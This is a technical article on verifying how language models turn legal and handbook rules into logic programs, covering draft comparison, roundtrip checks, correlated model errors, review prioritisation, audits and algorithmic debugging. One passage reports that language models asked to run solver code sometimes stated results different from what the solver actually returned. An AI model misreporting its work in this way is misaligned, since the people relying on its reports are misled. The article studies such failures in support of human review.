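In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) apply the comparison to the rules themselves. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, formalize ten provisions of EU law on subjects such as data protection, unfair contract terms and state aid. Each provision leads to a yes-or-no result, such as whether a contract term is unfair. The models wrote trees of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. These trees are simpler than logic programs, but reviewers have to judge their meaning in the same way.

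Different models rarely choose the same names or level of detail, so the concepts in their drafts must be matched before the drafts can be compared. Vernie and Grabmair used Claude Opus 4.6 to group conditions that play the same legal role. If one draft splits a concept into parts that the other lacks, the comparison ignores the parts and treats the whole concept as one true-or-false variable. They chose this model because its groupings changed least between repeated runs, but they could not measure whether the groupings were correct, since two lawyers might well match the same concepts differently. A wrong match could create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

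The next step is to find the edge cases. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate it with an invented provision. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if "(a)" the retention period has expired; "(b)" the person has asked for erasure. The text doesn't specify whether one of these grounds is enough or both are needed. In Prolog, the two readings look like this:

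```
% Draft A: either ground is enough
delete(D) :- period_over(D).
delete(D) :- erasure_requested(D).

% Draft B: both grounds are needed
delete(D) :- period_over(D), erasure_requested(D).

% The same in both drafts
may_keep(D) :- legal_basis(D), \+ delete(D).
```

With three conditions, a person can check every combination by hand:

| Legal basis | Period over | Erasure requested | Draft A: may keep? | Draft B: may keep? |
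|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | **No** | **Yes** |
| Yes | No | Yes | **No** | **Yes** |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Either | Either | No | No |

If b, p and e stand for the three conditions, draft A allows the organisation to keep the data when b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e) is true, and draft B when b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e) is true. The disagreement function is true when exactly one of these formulas is true. It simplifies to b ∧ (p ⊕ e), where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". The drafts therefore differ when there is a legal basis and exactly one of the two grounds for deletion applies.

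This gives two minimal edge cases where a legal basis exists: the period has expired and there is no request, or the period has not expired and there is a request. They are minimal because the drafts could agree if any condition were removed. Without a legal basis, for instance, neither draft lets the organisation keep the data. Minimal cases are more useful for longer provisions. If a provision has 20 conditions, an edge case that fixes three of them covers all 131,072 combinations of the other 17.

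To list the edge cases, the solver finds a set of facts on which the drafts differ and drops every fact that isn't needed for the difference. It records the reduced set, excludes the combinations that set covers, and searches again until it finds no more differences.

The software then looks for the root cause of each edge case, which is the deepest shared concept on which the drafts are bound to differ. Here the drafts disagree about keeping the data only because they disagree about deleting it, so deletion is the root cause of both edge cases. The software groups edge cases that have the same root cause and the same difference in logic, and keeps the shortest case from each group. A language model turns that case into a scenario for a lawyer. In the example, a hospital holds a patient's records on a statutory basis, the retention period expired last month and the patient has not asked for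 erasure. The question is whether the hospital may keep the records.

One answer may not settle the rule, though. If the lawyer answers no, draft B is wrong, but draft A may be wrong too. Perhaps only the expired period matters and a request alone changes nothing. To rule that out, the lawyer would also have to judge the second edge case, which the grouping leaves out.

The nine models produced 360 pairs of drafts, of which 304 had enough matched structure for a useful comparison. About half of these pairs were logically equivalent. The others each had between one and 58,283 edge cases. Grouping the edge cases and limiting each provision to 25 scenarios left 148 scenarios across all ten provisions. When a provision exceeded the limit, the software dropped the cases with the most conditions first, so it may have lost some disagreements about narrow exceptions.

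Comparing the structure of the drafts would not have been a substitute, because how much structure two drafts shared was almost unrelated to their number of edge cases (a correlation of 0.09). More than half of the pairs that shared the most structure still disagreed on at least one case.

### A real ambiguity and a plain mistake

One of the scenarios concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. A company sells such a system to police forces, and the system is not used to label or filter lawfully acquired data. Four models' drafts prohibit the system (Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3), and four allow it (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5). The ninth model's draft does not contain the point in dispute.

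The models split over one exception, which covers labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and then mentions categorizing biometric data in law enforcement. Four models treated law enforcement as a separate exception, while the other four also required the data to be lawfully acquired. Vernie and Grabmair found the same dispute outside the models. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading. A vote among models could not resolve this, and a pipeline that used only one of them would have adopted one reading without flagging the ambiguity.

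In another scenario, the disagreement came from an ordinary mistake. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers from terms that were not individually negotiated. A term counts as not negotiated if it was drafted in advance and the consumer could not influence it, and a seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated has to prove it. In the scenario, a gym manager improvises a clause limiting the gym's liability to €500, gives the customer no chance to change it and cannot prove that they negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's draft treats the clause as fair because it counts a term as not negotiated only if the term was drafted in advance and the seller also fails to prove negotiation. The drafts by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 require only one of these conditions. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi K2.5 wrong, since the rule about proof is meant to protect the consumer and is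 not an extra condition.

Correcting one draft fixes the error in the gym case, but in the AI Act case somebody with the authority to choose an interpretation has to do so, and the choice has to be recorded.

The comparison also missed an error in the gym case, because Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both made it and their drafts therefore produced no edge case. Both used the test for advance drafting as the definition of "not individually negotiated", although the directive gives it as only one way a term can qualify. Vernie and Grabmair also formalized each article without the definitions and guidelines that a lawyer would consult and did not test the scenarios with lawyers.

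### Roundtrip checking

In a roundtrip check, a language model formalizes a rule, translates the result back into English and then formalizes that English version. A solver checks whether the two formalizations are equivalent and produces a proof or a counterexample. Habib and colleagues' access-control system also uses back-translation, but it relies on a model to judge whether two English sentences match.

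In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested it on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. All formalizations for a code used the same prepared vocabulary, so their concepts did not need to be matched. When the two versions differed, a language model judged which of the three translation steps had gone wrong. The pipeline then repaired that step and repeated the later ones, with a limit of three attempts.

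To estimate whether the meaning had survived, a smaller language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. Amrollahi and colleagues counted a rule as having drifted if this model found the two texts unrelated or contradictory:

| Rules and model | Passed before repair | Passed after repair | Drift among passed rules | Drift among failed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
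| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules that failed the check were more likely to have drifted, so a failure is a reason to look at a rule. But many more rules passed than failed, so a person who read only the failures would miss about 70% of the drifted rules. Across the four rows, the percentages correspond to 57 drifted rules that passed and 23 that failed. These counts are rough because the drift measure is unreliable on legal text.

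The higher pass rates after repair also overstate the improvement in the rules. Only a repair to the first step changes the formalization that would go into use. A repair to the other steps changes the back-translation or the second formalization until the versions match. Claude Opus 4.6 attributed the mismatch to the first step in only 25% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 32% for the wildlife rules. GPT-5.2 did so in 83% and 97%, but mostly because of the prompt's wording. Without the instruction to examine the steps in order, the shares fell to 9% and 16%.

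The 26 rules that no repair method fixed are probably a better list for human review. Some needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked. Others had nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions that suspend a duty, or numerical limits that depend on another fact.

Roundtrip checking can miss errors in the first formalization because the second is based on the back-translation, not on the source. If the first step turns "12+ months" into `> 12`, a faithful back-translation reads "more than 12 months", and a faithful second formalization is again `> 12`. The two formalizations match, so the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a condition dropped in the first formalization goes unnoticed for the same reason. Independent drafts from the source at least give another model a chance to read "12+" correctly.

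### The smallest set of missing assumptions

Formalizations can also differ because the text omits something lawyers would take for granted. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in confidentiality agreements. One agreement allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Unless the agreement also states that purpose, it doesn't follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, though most readers might think it does.

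The researchers relabelled 400 such questions from an existing dataset according to strict logic. They changed 89 labels from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neutral", which means that the text neither proves nor disproves the statement. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or was neutral.

Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to show lawyers these gaps. When the solver returns "neutral", it would look for the smallest set of additional assumptions that would change the verdict. The lawyer would then accept or reject those assumptions instead of listing all relevant background knowledge in advance. For the confidentiality agreement, the only assumption would be that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

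Looking for cases where a constraint solver returns "unknown" could reveal some gaps that comparing drafts would miss. If every draft omits the rule for part-time employees, the drafts agree, but the solver still returns "unknown" for Carla, who works part-time. A search for missing assumptions could then start from her case. This would not work with plain negation as failure, which would reject her instead of returning "unknown".

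The proposal is untested, and it needs a source for the list of possible assumptions. In the same study, a language model formalizing a clause about returning materials added permissions and continuing duties that the clause did not contain. If the possible assumptions were invented, the smallest set of them would be of little use to a lawyer.

The result also has to come from running the solver. When Wang and colleagues asked five language models to write solver code and report its result, all five sometimes reported a different result from the one the solver returned when run. This happened in 15% of cases for the best model and 53% for the worst.

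### Errors that every draft shares

Comparing drafts can reveal an error only if at least one draft doesn't contain it. Language models often make the same mistakes, so comparison often misses errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

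Later results on legal questions are worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Sending every disagreement to a person would keep the correct minority answers that majority voting discards, but people would also see many questions on which only one weak model was wrong.

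Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers per question from various models and settings. In one group of results on graduate-level science questions, a model's repeated answers were highly consistent in 77% of the entries, and 48% of those entries were wrong.

Most pipelines would compare only two or three drafts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

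```
false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))
```

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.26, both would accept 2.2%, so comparing the models would expose 56% of the better model's errors. With a correlation of 0.36, the comparison would expose 43%.

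These two correlations are averages from the study, which covered 15 open-weight models and used classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The lower value is for pairs of models from different families and the higher one for pairs from the same family. The difference had little practical effect. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in pairs from different families and 9.8% in pairs from the same family, and the order reversed with another type of classifier. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

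*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) comes closer to the problem of formalizing a text, because it tests programs, which are much more complex than true-or-false claims. It repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently implemented the same specification for a missile-defence program, but uses AI coding agents to write the programs, in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

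Most of the shared faults came from two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both require finding the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This passage was hard but not ambiguous. An ambiguity about how to measure an angle caused a smaller group of failures.

Taking the majority result of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This reduction overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures and the other two programs could always outvote it. The common faults remained, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, close to the number for a typical program with the circle fault. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so comparing all 48 would have exposed the circle fault to anyone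 who examined the differences.

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, provides the most direct test of the method on formalized requirements. Two Claude models independently formalized each requirement in four hardware designs, and a solver compared the results. Only 44 of the 98 formalizations matched the intended meaning. All 45 disagreements between the two models involved real errors, so reviewers would not have wasted time on harmless differences.

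Correctness also improved. When the pipeline relied on one model's reading of each requirement, it approved 56 of 244 requirements that a design violated. With the comparison and the system's other checks, it approved none. As with AWS's service, this had a drawback. On the correct designs, the system accepted only 31 of 104 readings without human review, compared with 92 when it relied on one model.

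Shared errors appeared in a second test, on ten programming tasks with deliberately flawed instructions. The system wrongly approved 3 of 33 violations, all from one task in which both formalizers and all three models that wrote code had interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way. Every model in the study was a Claude model, so a more varied group might have done better, although Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest the difference would be small.

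A solver can find some unclear instructions even when the drafts agree. In one of Shashank's tasks, a shop offers free shipping from $50 and requires that adding items never lowers the total. With shipping, a $49.99 basket costs $54.98, while a $50 basket costs $50, so the two rules cannot both hold. The solver found this pair of baskets before anyone had written the program, and the shop can decide which rule takes priority. The system found nine of the ten planted conflicts like this.

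Another remedy is to request a draft that disagrees with the others. In Shashank's test, adding another reading of the ambiguous phrase removed all three wrong approvals. For the parental-leave rule, if every draft contains `> 12`, a pipeline could request one more draft that uses a reasonable interpretation of "12+" not found in the others. That draft would probably contain `>= 12`, and the solver would return Ben's case.

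## Setting review priorities by the consequences of an error

Disagreement between drafts suggests that a rule may be wrong, but it doesn't show how much harm an error would do. A long handbook can produce hundreds of rules, and reviewers who can't read them all should start with the ones where a correction would prevent the most harm.

### A criterion for reviewing a rule

Let p be the chance that a rule is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer corrects it if it is wrong, L the loss if the error stays, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, it is p·(1 − d)·L, plus the cost c. The review is therefore worthwhile if

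```
p·d·L > c
```

Reviewers can also spoil a correct rule. Someone who reads "12+ months" as "more than 12" might change a correct `>=` to `>`. If s is the chance of spoiling a correct rule, and the new error also costs L, the criterion becomes

```
p·d·L − (1 − p)·s·L > c
```

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent condition for checking figures that software extracts from invoices and bank statements. It uses a single number, the chance that an item is still wrong after review, instead of the d and s in the criterion above. Using d and s separately is useful because the errors left after review also depend on how many there were before it. Lonkar's paper is purely theoretical, so anyone applying the criterion has to measure d and s, for example by mixing rules with known errors and rules known to be correct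 into the reviewer's usual work.

Suppose one rule cancels health insurance for employees on long unpaid leave. An error in this rule would wrongly cancel two policies a year, at a loss of $50,000 each. Another rule sets the meal allowance for business trips, and an error in it would misstate 600 claims a year by $5 each. Assume that either error would go unnoticed for a year, that the reviewer corrects 70% of wrong rules and introduces errors into 2% of correct ones, and that each review costs $200.

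| | Insurance rule | Meal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if wrong (L) | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| Chance of being wrong (p) | 5% | 10% |
| Expected gain from correction | $3,500 | $210 |
| Expected harm from spoiling | $1,900 | $54 |
| Net benefit before cost | $1,600 | $156 |
| Worth $200? | Yes | No |

The insurance rule should come first, even though the meal rule is twice as likely to be wrong and an error in it would affect 300 times as many cases. Without the term for spoiled rules, the meal rule would have only just qualified.

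Spoiling also cancels more than half of the gain from reviewing the insurance rule. With this reviewer, even a free review does more harm than good if the rule's chance of being wrong is below s/(d + s), or 2.8%. The size of the loss doesn't affect this threshold because it multiplies both the expected benefit and the expected harm. It is sensible to keep reviewing rules whose errors would be grave, but to control the edits, for example by having a second person confirm each change. If confirmation halved the spoiling rate without blocking good corrections, the net benefit of reviewing the insurance rule would rise to $2,550.

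If more rules pass the test than reviewers have time to check, reviewers can rank the rules by net benefit per hour and work down the list. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this situation by also counting the delay that each review causes for the rest of the queue against that review. In the model, reviewers check fewer drafts when their time is scarce, and more when errors do more harm or review works well.

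Some losses, such as being wrongly refused citizenship, have no sensible price. Lonkar recommends measuring losses in money only where there is evidence for the amounts, and otherwise classing items by severity according to how they are used. An error in a date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when the date sets a filing deadline. An organisation can then require review of every rule in the most severe class. It must also require review wherever the law requires human oversight.

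### Estimating impact from the program

Part of the loss can be estimated from the program. Suppose the handbook program defines full-time work and uses the definition in several places:

```
full_time(X) :- weekly_hours(X, H), H >= 35.
eligible(X)  :- full_time(X), tenure_months(X, M), M >= 12.
refused(X)   :- applied(X), \+ eligible(X).
pension(X)   :- full_time(X), \+ on_probation(X).
parking(X)   :- full_time(X), drives_to_work(X).
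```

An error in the first rule can affect all four conclusions below it, while an error in the last rule affects only parking. Software can trace these effects by listing the rules that use a conclusion as a condition, then the rules that use those rules' conclusions, and so on. Negation as failure reverses the direction of an error, so if 35 hours is too high, fewer people qualify for leave, a pension or parking, but more applicants are refused.

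The same search can run backwards from decisions that are hard to undo. If someone marks `refused` as hard to undo because a parent who is refused leave can't take it years later, the search returns the rules for `refused`, `eligible` and `full_time`, but not the parking rule.

The company can estimate how many people an error in a rule would affect by altering the rule and running the program again on past cases. Counting the conclusions that depend on the rule doesn't provide this estimate. If 9 of last year's 400 applicants were full-time employees with exactly 12 months of tenure, replacing `>= 12` with `> 12` changes 9 decisions. When Xiao and Cai restored a missing instruction in a tax program, 27 of 300 answers changed. The most informative alterations resemble the errors that language models make, such as shifted limits and dropped conditions.

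A solver can search all possible cases, so it can find effects on situations that past cases don't cover. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for access policies.

### Comparing access policies before and after a change

Change-impact analysis finds every request that two versions of a policy treat differently. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues described it in 2005 in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*. A later thesis on their tool, Margrave, shows how an administrator can use it to list all the consequences of a "seemingly innocent policy change".

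Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, set out the underlying check. Software turns each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A solver then looks for requests that satisfy either of these combinations:

```
lost   = old ∧ ¬new      (allowed before, refused now)
gained = ¬old ∧ new      (refused before, allowed now)
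```

If neither has a solution, the two versions are equivalent. Otherwise, a model counter (software that counts a formula's solutions) can measure the size of the change. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) uses these two counts to compare how permissive policies are. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) lists existing tools, including Zelkova, which compares AWS policies at scale, and Quacky, which counts the requests a policy permits.

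Suppose a policy lets eight managers read 500 personnel files, which makes 4,000 permitted requests. An edit removes the words that limit them to reading, so they can also change and delete the files. The policy now permits 8,000 additional requests. Half of these are deletions, which may be irreversible.

Keeping the two counts separate matters because wrongful permissions and wrongful refusals are rarely equally serious. Even then, the counts are only a rough guide to harm. A change that lets 40 employees read one payroll file adds only 40 permitted requests, but those could do more harm than thousands of others. The counts can also include requests for resources that don't exist. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers give the example of a policy that should cover `project-data/*` but covers `project-*`. The second pattern matches an almost unlimited number of extra names, but the harm depends on which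 of them the organisation uses.

A language model is a poor substitute for the solver here. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers asked models to predict the outcome of 20 requests per policy, half of which the policy was expected to allow. The reasoning models got only 59 to 68% right, and guessing would get about 50%. Newer models should do better, but a solver gives an exact answer. Models are more useful for making that answer readable. In a user study, a tool that summarised the allowed requests raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. That kind of improvement would raise d in the criterion above.

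### Deferring decisions to people

The criterion also depends on p, the chance that a rule is wrong. Research on deferral addresses a similar question: when should an automated system pass a case to a person? *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) proposes a framework that makes this decision at two points. Before the model acts, an "ante hoc" delegator examines the task and assigns it to the model or a person. Afterwards, a "post hoc" delegator examines the model's output and decides whether a person should review it.

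Before the model acts, software can detect inputs that look unlike the model's training data. Afterwards, it can detect ambiguous cases, where a small difference would have changed the model's answer. In a handbook pipeline, a delegator that runs before the model might send a clause about "reasonable" adjustments directly to a lawyer, because interpreting it requires judgment. A delegator that runs after the model might send a rule for review when drafts conflict or a check fails.

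The framework is conceptual, and Scaraggi and colleagues illustrate it with driving and security alerts but don't test it. They cite a medical system, CoDoC, that uses a model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on its reading of a scan or ask a clinician. CoDoC needed fewer human readings than the usual workflows and gave fewer false alarms. Such a system can learn from the large numbers of scans with known diagnoses that hospitals have, but it would have much less to learn from at a company with 400 handbook rules, most of them unlike the others.

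Sending more work to people doesn't necessarily improve the results. Scaraggi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 experimental results, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person, which is also when reviewers have the most correct answers to change to wrong ones.

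### Why stated confidence is a weak guide

The simplest way to estimate p would be to ask the model how confident it is in each rule. On an unusual task, guessing an author's age, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of five out of six models was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Results on ordinary questions are better but uneven. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of 15 models judged their own accuracy better than the human tester did, but several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A reviewer who trusted the models' stated confidence would spend too much time on easy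 rules and too little on hard ones.

Mentioning the stakes can distort the estimate further. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether changes to software would fail their tests. One version of the prompt treated accepting a bad change as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and told the model to reject anything with at least a 9.1% chance of failing. This shouldn't affect the chance that the same code fails, but the stated probabilities differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average from those given when the two errors were treated as equally bad. Some of that difference was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four models it was clearly larger than that variation. Where other evidence gave no warning, Mistral's model gave the threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases.

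When the prompt set a high loss for mistakes, the models' decisions were worse than rejecting every change. Losses fell when Kudum and colleagues took the probabilities the models gave under equal losses and applied the 9.1% threshold in ordinary code. But this method did no better than rejecting everything, so the estimates were not good enough to justify accepting changes when mistakes were so harmful. A pipeline should still ask the model for the probability of an error without mentioning the consequences, then multiply by the loss in code.

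Measures based on the model's token probabilities are not reliably better. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, tested whether DeepSeek V3's token probabilities could identify wrong solver programs. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong program as less certain than a randomly chosen correct one. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

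Sampling several programs and measuring how much their structure varied gave a score of 0.93 for one model on logic puzzles, but only 0.54 for another model on the same puzzles. The 0.93 is also less impressive than it looks, because the published figures are consistent with only one wrong program in a sample of about 100. Combining many signals gave scores of 0.76 to 0.79 in the other three comparisons. Scores in that range can help reviewers decide what to read first, but they are too low to justify skipping a rule where an error would have serious consequences.

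Past errors are a better basis for estimating p. If reviewers have corrected 8 of 80 rules that contain a numerical limit, 10% is a reasonable first estimate for the next such rule from the same pipeline, or somewhat more if reviewers miss errors.

### Random audits of the remaining rules

Reviewers can estimate how many errors remain in the unread rules by checking a random sample. If a share p of the rules is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen rules are all correct is about (1 − p)^n. When reviewers find no errors, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

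```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Rules checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the share of wrong rules |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Suppose 400 rules are unread and a reviewer checks 100 of them at random without finding an error. The formula gives an upper bound of 3%, or 12 rules. The exact bound is 10 rules, because the sample covers a quarter of the unread rules. If the reviewer notices only 70% of errors, the 3% bound rises to about 4% (3% divided by 0.7).

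Reviewers also have to sample the rules individually. Someone who picks three chapters and reads every rule in them may check 100 rules and still miss a misreading that recurs throughout a fourth. Lonkar similarly warns against treating pages from one bank statement as independent evidence.

DeonticBench, the collection of legal cases with Prolog programs, provides a useful checklist for such an audit. After a model had written a first batch of programs, Dou and colleagues sent a random subset to human experts, who checked four things:

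- The program includes every legally relevant condition.
- It states the facts of the case correctly and doesn't give away the known answer.
- It runs without warnings or errors.
- Its result matches the known answer.

Software can check the last two, so experts should spend their time on the first two. If a program failed, the model rewrote it, and any edited program had to run again before the experts accepted it.

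This procedure improved the programs but was not an audit of the finished collection. Dou and colleagues gave the model accepted programs as worked examples, and the model then wrote the rest. The programs it wrote had to run and give the known answer, but the tax program that counted Bob twice and left out Alice could pass that test. An audit would sample the finished programs and record every error before anyone corrected it. Even if a sample of 300 programs had no errors, about 60 of the programs for DeonticBench's 6,232 tasks could still be faulty.

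Random audits are bad at finding rare, serious errors. If one of the 400 handbook rules wrongly cancels health insurance, a random sample of 100 rules has a 25% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 380 rules. Sampling decisions instead of rules is even worse. If the insurance rule decides 4 of 20,000 cases a year, a random sample of 300 cases has about a 6% chance of including any of them.

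The company can avoid this by reading every rule that leads to a decision that is hard to undo and sampling only the others. If there are 40 such rules, a reviewer with time for 100 can read all 40 and choose 60 of the remaining 360 at random. If the reviewer finds no errors in those 60, the company gets a looser bound on the error rate of the remaining rules, about 5% instead of 3%.

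## Locating a faulty rule by asking an expert about results

Reading rules in order of risk can prevent wrong decisions, but sometimes a wrong decision comes first and someone has to find the rule that caused it. The decision may depend on dozens of rules, and the person who notices the mistake may be unable to read any of them. In algorithmic debugging, which Ehud Shapiro introduced for logic programs in 1982, that person answers questions about whether particular results are right, and the software uses the answers to find the faulty rule.

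### From a wrong conclusion to a wrong rule

When Prolog derives a conclusion, the steps form a proof tree, with the conclusion at the top, the conclusions that support it directly underneath, and the facts at the bottom. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how a debugger uses this tree. The debugger repeats the faulty run, records the tree and asks an expert about one conclusion at a time, looking for a wrong conclusion whose supporting conclusions are all correct. The rule that connects them must be faulty, because it derived a false conclusion from true ones.

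If the decision at the top of the tree is wrong, the tree must contain a wrong conclusion whose supporting conclusions are all right. The search for it starts at the top. If all the conclusions directly supporting the decision are right, the top rule is faulty. Otherwise, the search moves down to one that is wrong and repeats the test. The tree is finite, so the search has to stop, at the latest at a wrong conclusion with nothing beneath it, which is a false fact. This works only if the expert's answers are correct. Each search is only guaranteed to find one fault, so someone has to run the case again after the repair.

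Suppose a longer version of the leave program decides who receives full pay during parental leave. Under the handbook, months of unpaid leave don't count towards an employee's service, but the language model missed that sentence:

```
full_pay(X)          :- gave_notice(X), eligible(X).
eligible(X)          :- full_time(X), established(X).
established(X)       :- service_months(X, M), M >= 12, passed_probation(X).
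service_months(X, M) :- employed_months(X, M).
```

Four more rules derive notice, full-time work, probation and months of employment from the personnel records. Dora joined the company 14 months ago and spent five of those months on unpaid leave, so she has nine months of service. The program nevertheless grants her full pay. This is the proof tree without the personnel records and the arithmetic:

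```
full_pay(dora)
├─ gave_notice(dora)
└─ eligible(dora)
   ├─ full_time(dora)
   └─ established(dora)
      ├─ service_months(dora, 14)
      │  └─ employed_months(dora, 14)
      └─ passed_probation(dora)
```

The personnel manager already knows that the top line is wrong. In a top-down search, the manager checks the conclusions directly beneath it until finding a wrong one, then does the same beneath that one. Divide-and-query, another of Shapiro's methods, selects the conclusion whose part of the tree comes closest to containing half of the remaining suspects.

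| Question | Top-down | Divide-and-query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did Dora give notice? Yes | Is Dora an established employee? No |
| 2 | Is she eligible for leave? No | Does she have 14 months of service? No |
| 3 | Does she work full time? Yes | Did she join 14 months ago? Yes |
| 4 | Is she an established employee? No | |
| 5 | Does she have 14 months of service? No | |
| 6 | Did she join 14 months ago? Yes | |

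Both searches end at the rule for `service_months`, without the manager having to look at any rules. That rule derived an incorrect 14 months of service from a correct 14 months of employment.

Divide-and-query was faster because each answer halved the number of suspects. The tree has eight conclusions, four of them in the part headed by `established(dora)`. A "no" leaves those four as suspects, and a "yes" leaves the other four. The second question leaves two and the third leaves one, so this method would take three questions whichever rule was faulty. The top-down search would take between one and six, or 4.25 on average if every rule were equally likely to be at fault. It needs fewer questions than divide-and-query when the fault is near the top. For example, it would take two if the rule for `full_pay` were wrong.

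Divide-and-query helps more on larger trees, since narrowing 1,000 suspects to one by repeated halving takes only about ten questions. But some trees can't be halved. If a decision rests directly on 30 separate conditions, with nothing underneath them, each "yes" removes only one suspect.

In *Practical Declarative Debugging of Mercury Programs*, MacLarty (2005) compared divide-and-query with top-down search on real bugs in a debugger for Mercury, a language related to Prolog. For the first bug, divide-and-query needed 11 questions and top-down search needed 12. For the second, which was in a shallow tree, divide-and-query needed 8 and top-down search needed 5. MacLarty also found that divide-and-query jumps between unrelated parts of a program, which makes its questions harder for someone who doesn't know the code. This should be less of a problem when all the questions concern one employee's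 application.

A single wrong answer can send either search to the wrong rule. If the manager mistakenly accepts that Dora is an established employee, divide-and-query ends at the rule for `eligible`, which is correct. The manager may still notice the mistake if the debugger shows the step it identified as faulty, "Dora works full time and is established, so she is eligible", because that reasoning matches the handbook. The manager then needs to take back the earlier answer, and Caballero and colleagues were surprised to find that most debuggers don't allow this.

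### Missing answers

Ben's case is different because the original program should have derived `eligible(ben)` but didn't. A failed query has no proof, so the debugger instead records everything Prolog tried. At each point, it asks the expert whether the program found all the answers it should have.

Prolog correctly found that Ben works full time and has 12 months of tenure, and the test 12 > 12 correctly failed. Every intermediate result is right, but no rule produces the conclusion the manager expects, so the debugger reports that the rules for `eligible` are incomplete. Prolog also correctly found that Carla, the part-time employee, doesn't work full time, and the debugger gives the same diagnosis for her.

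Ben's case needs a change to a limit, and Carla's needs a rule that nobody has written. Drabent (2023), in *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis*, argues that no method can narrow down the error further. Even a faulty rule usually has several possible corrections, each keeping a different part of it, so results alone can't show which part is wrong. The debugger can show the manager which conclusion is missing, but someone still has to consult the handbook to work out the repair.

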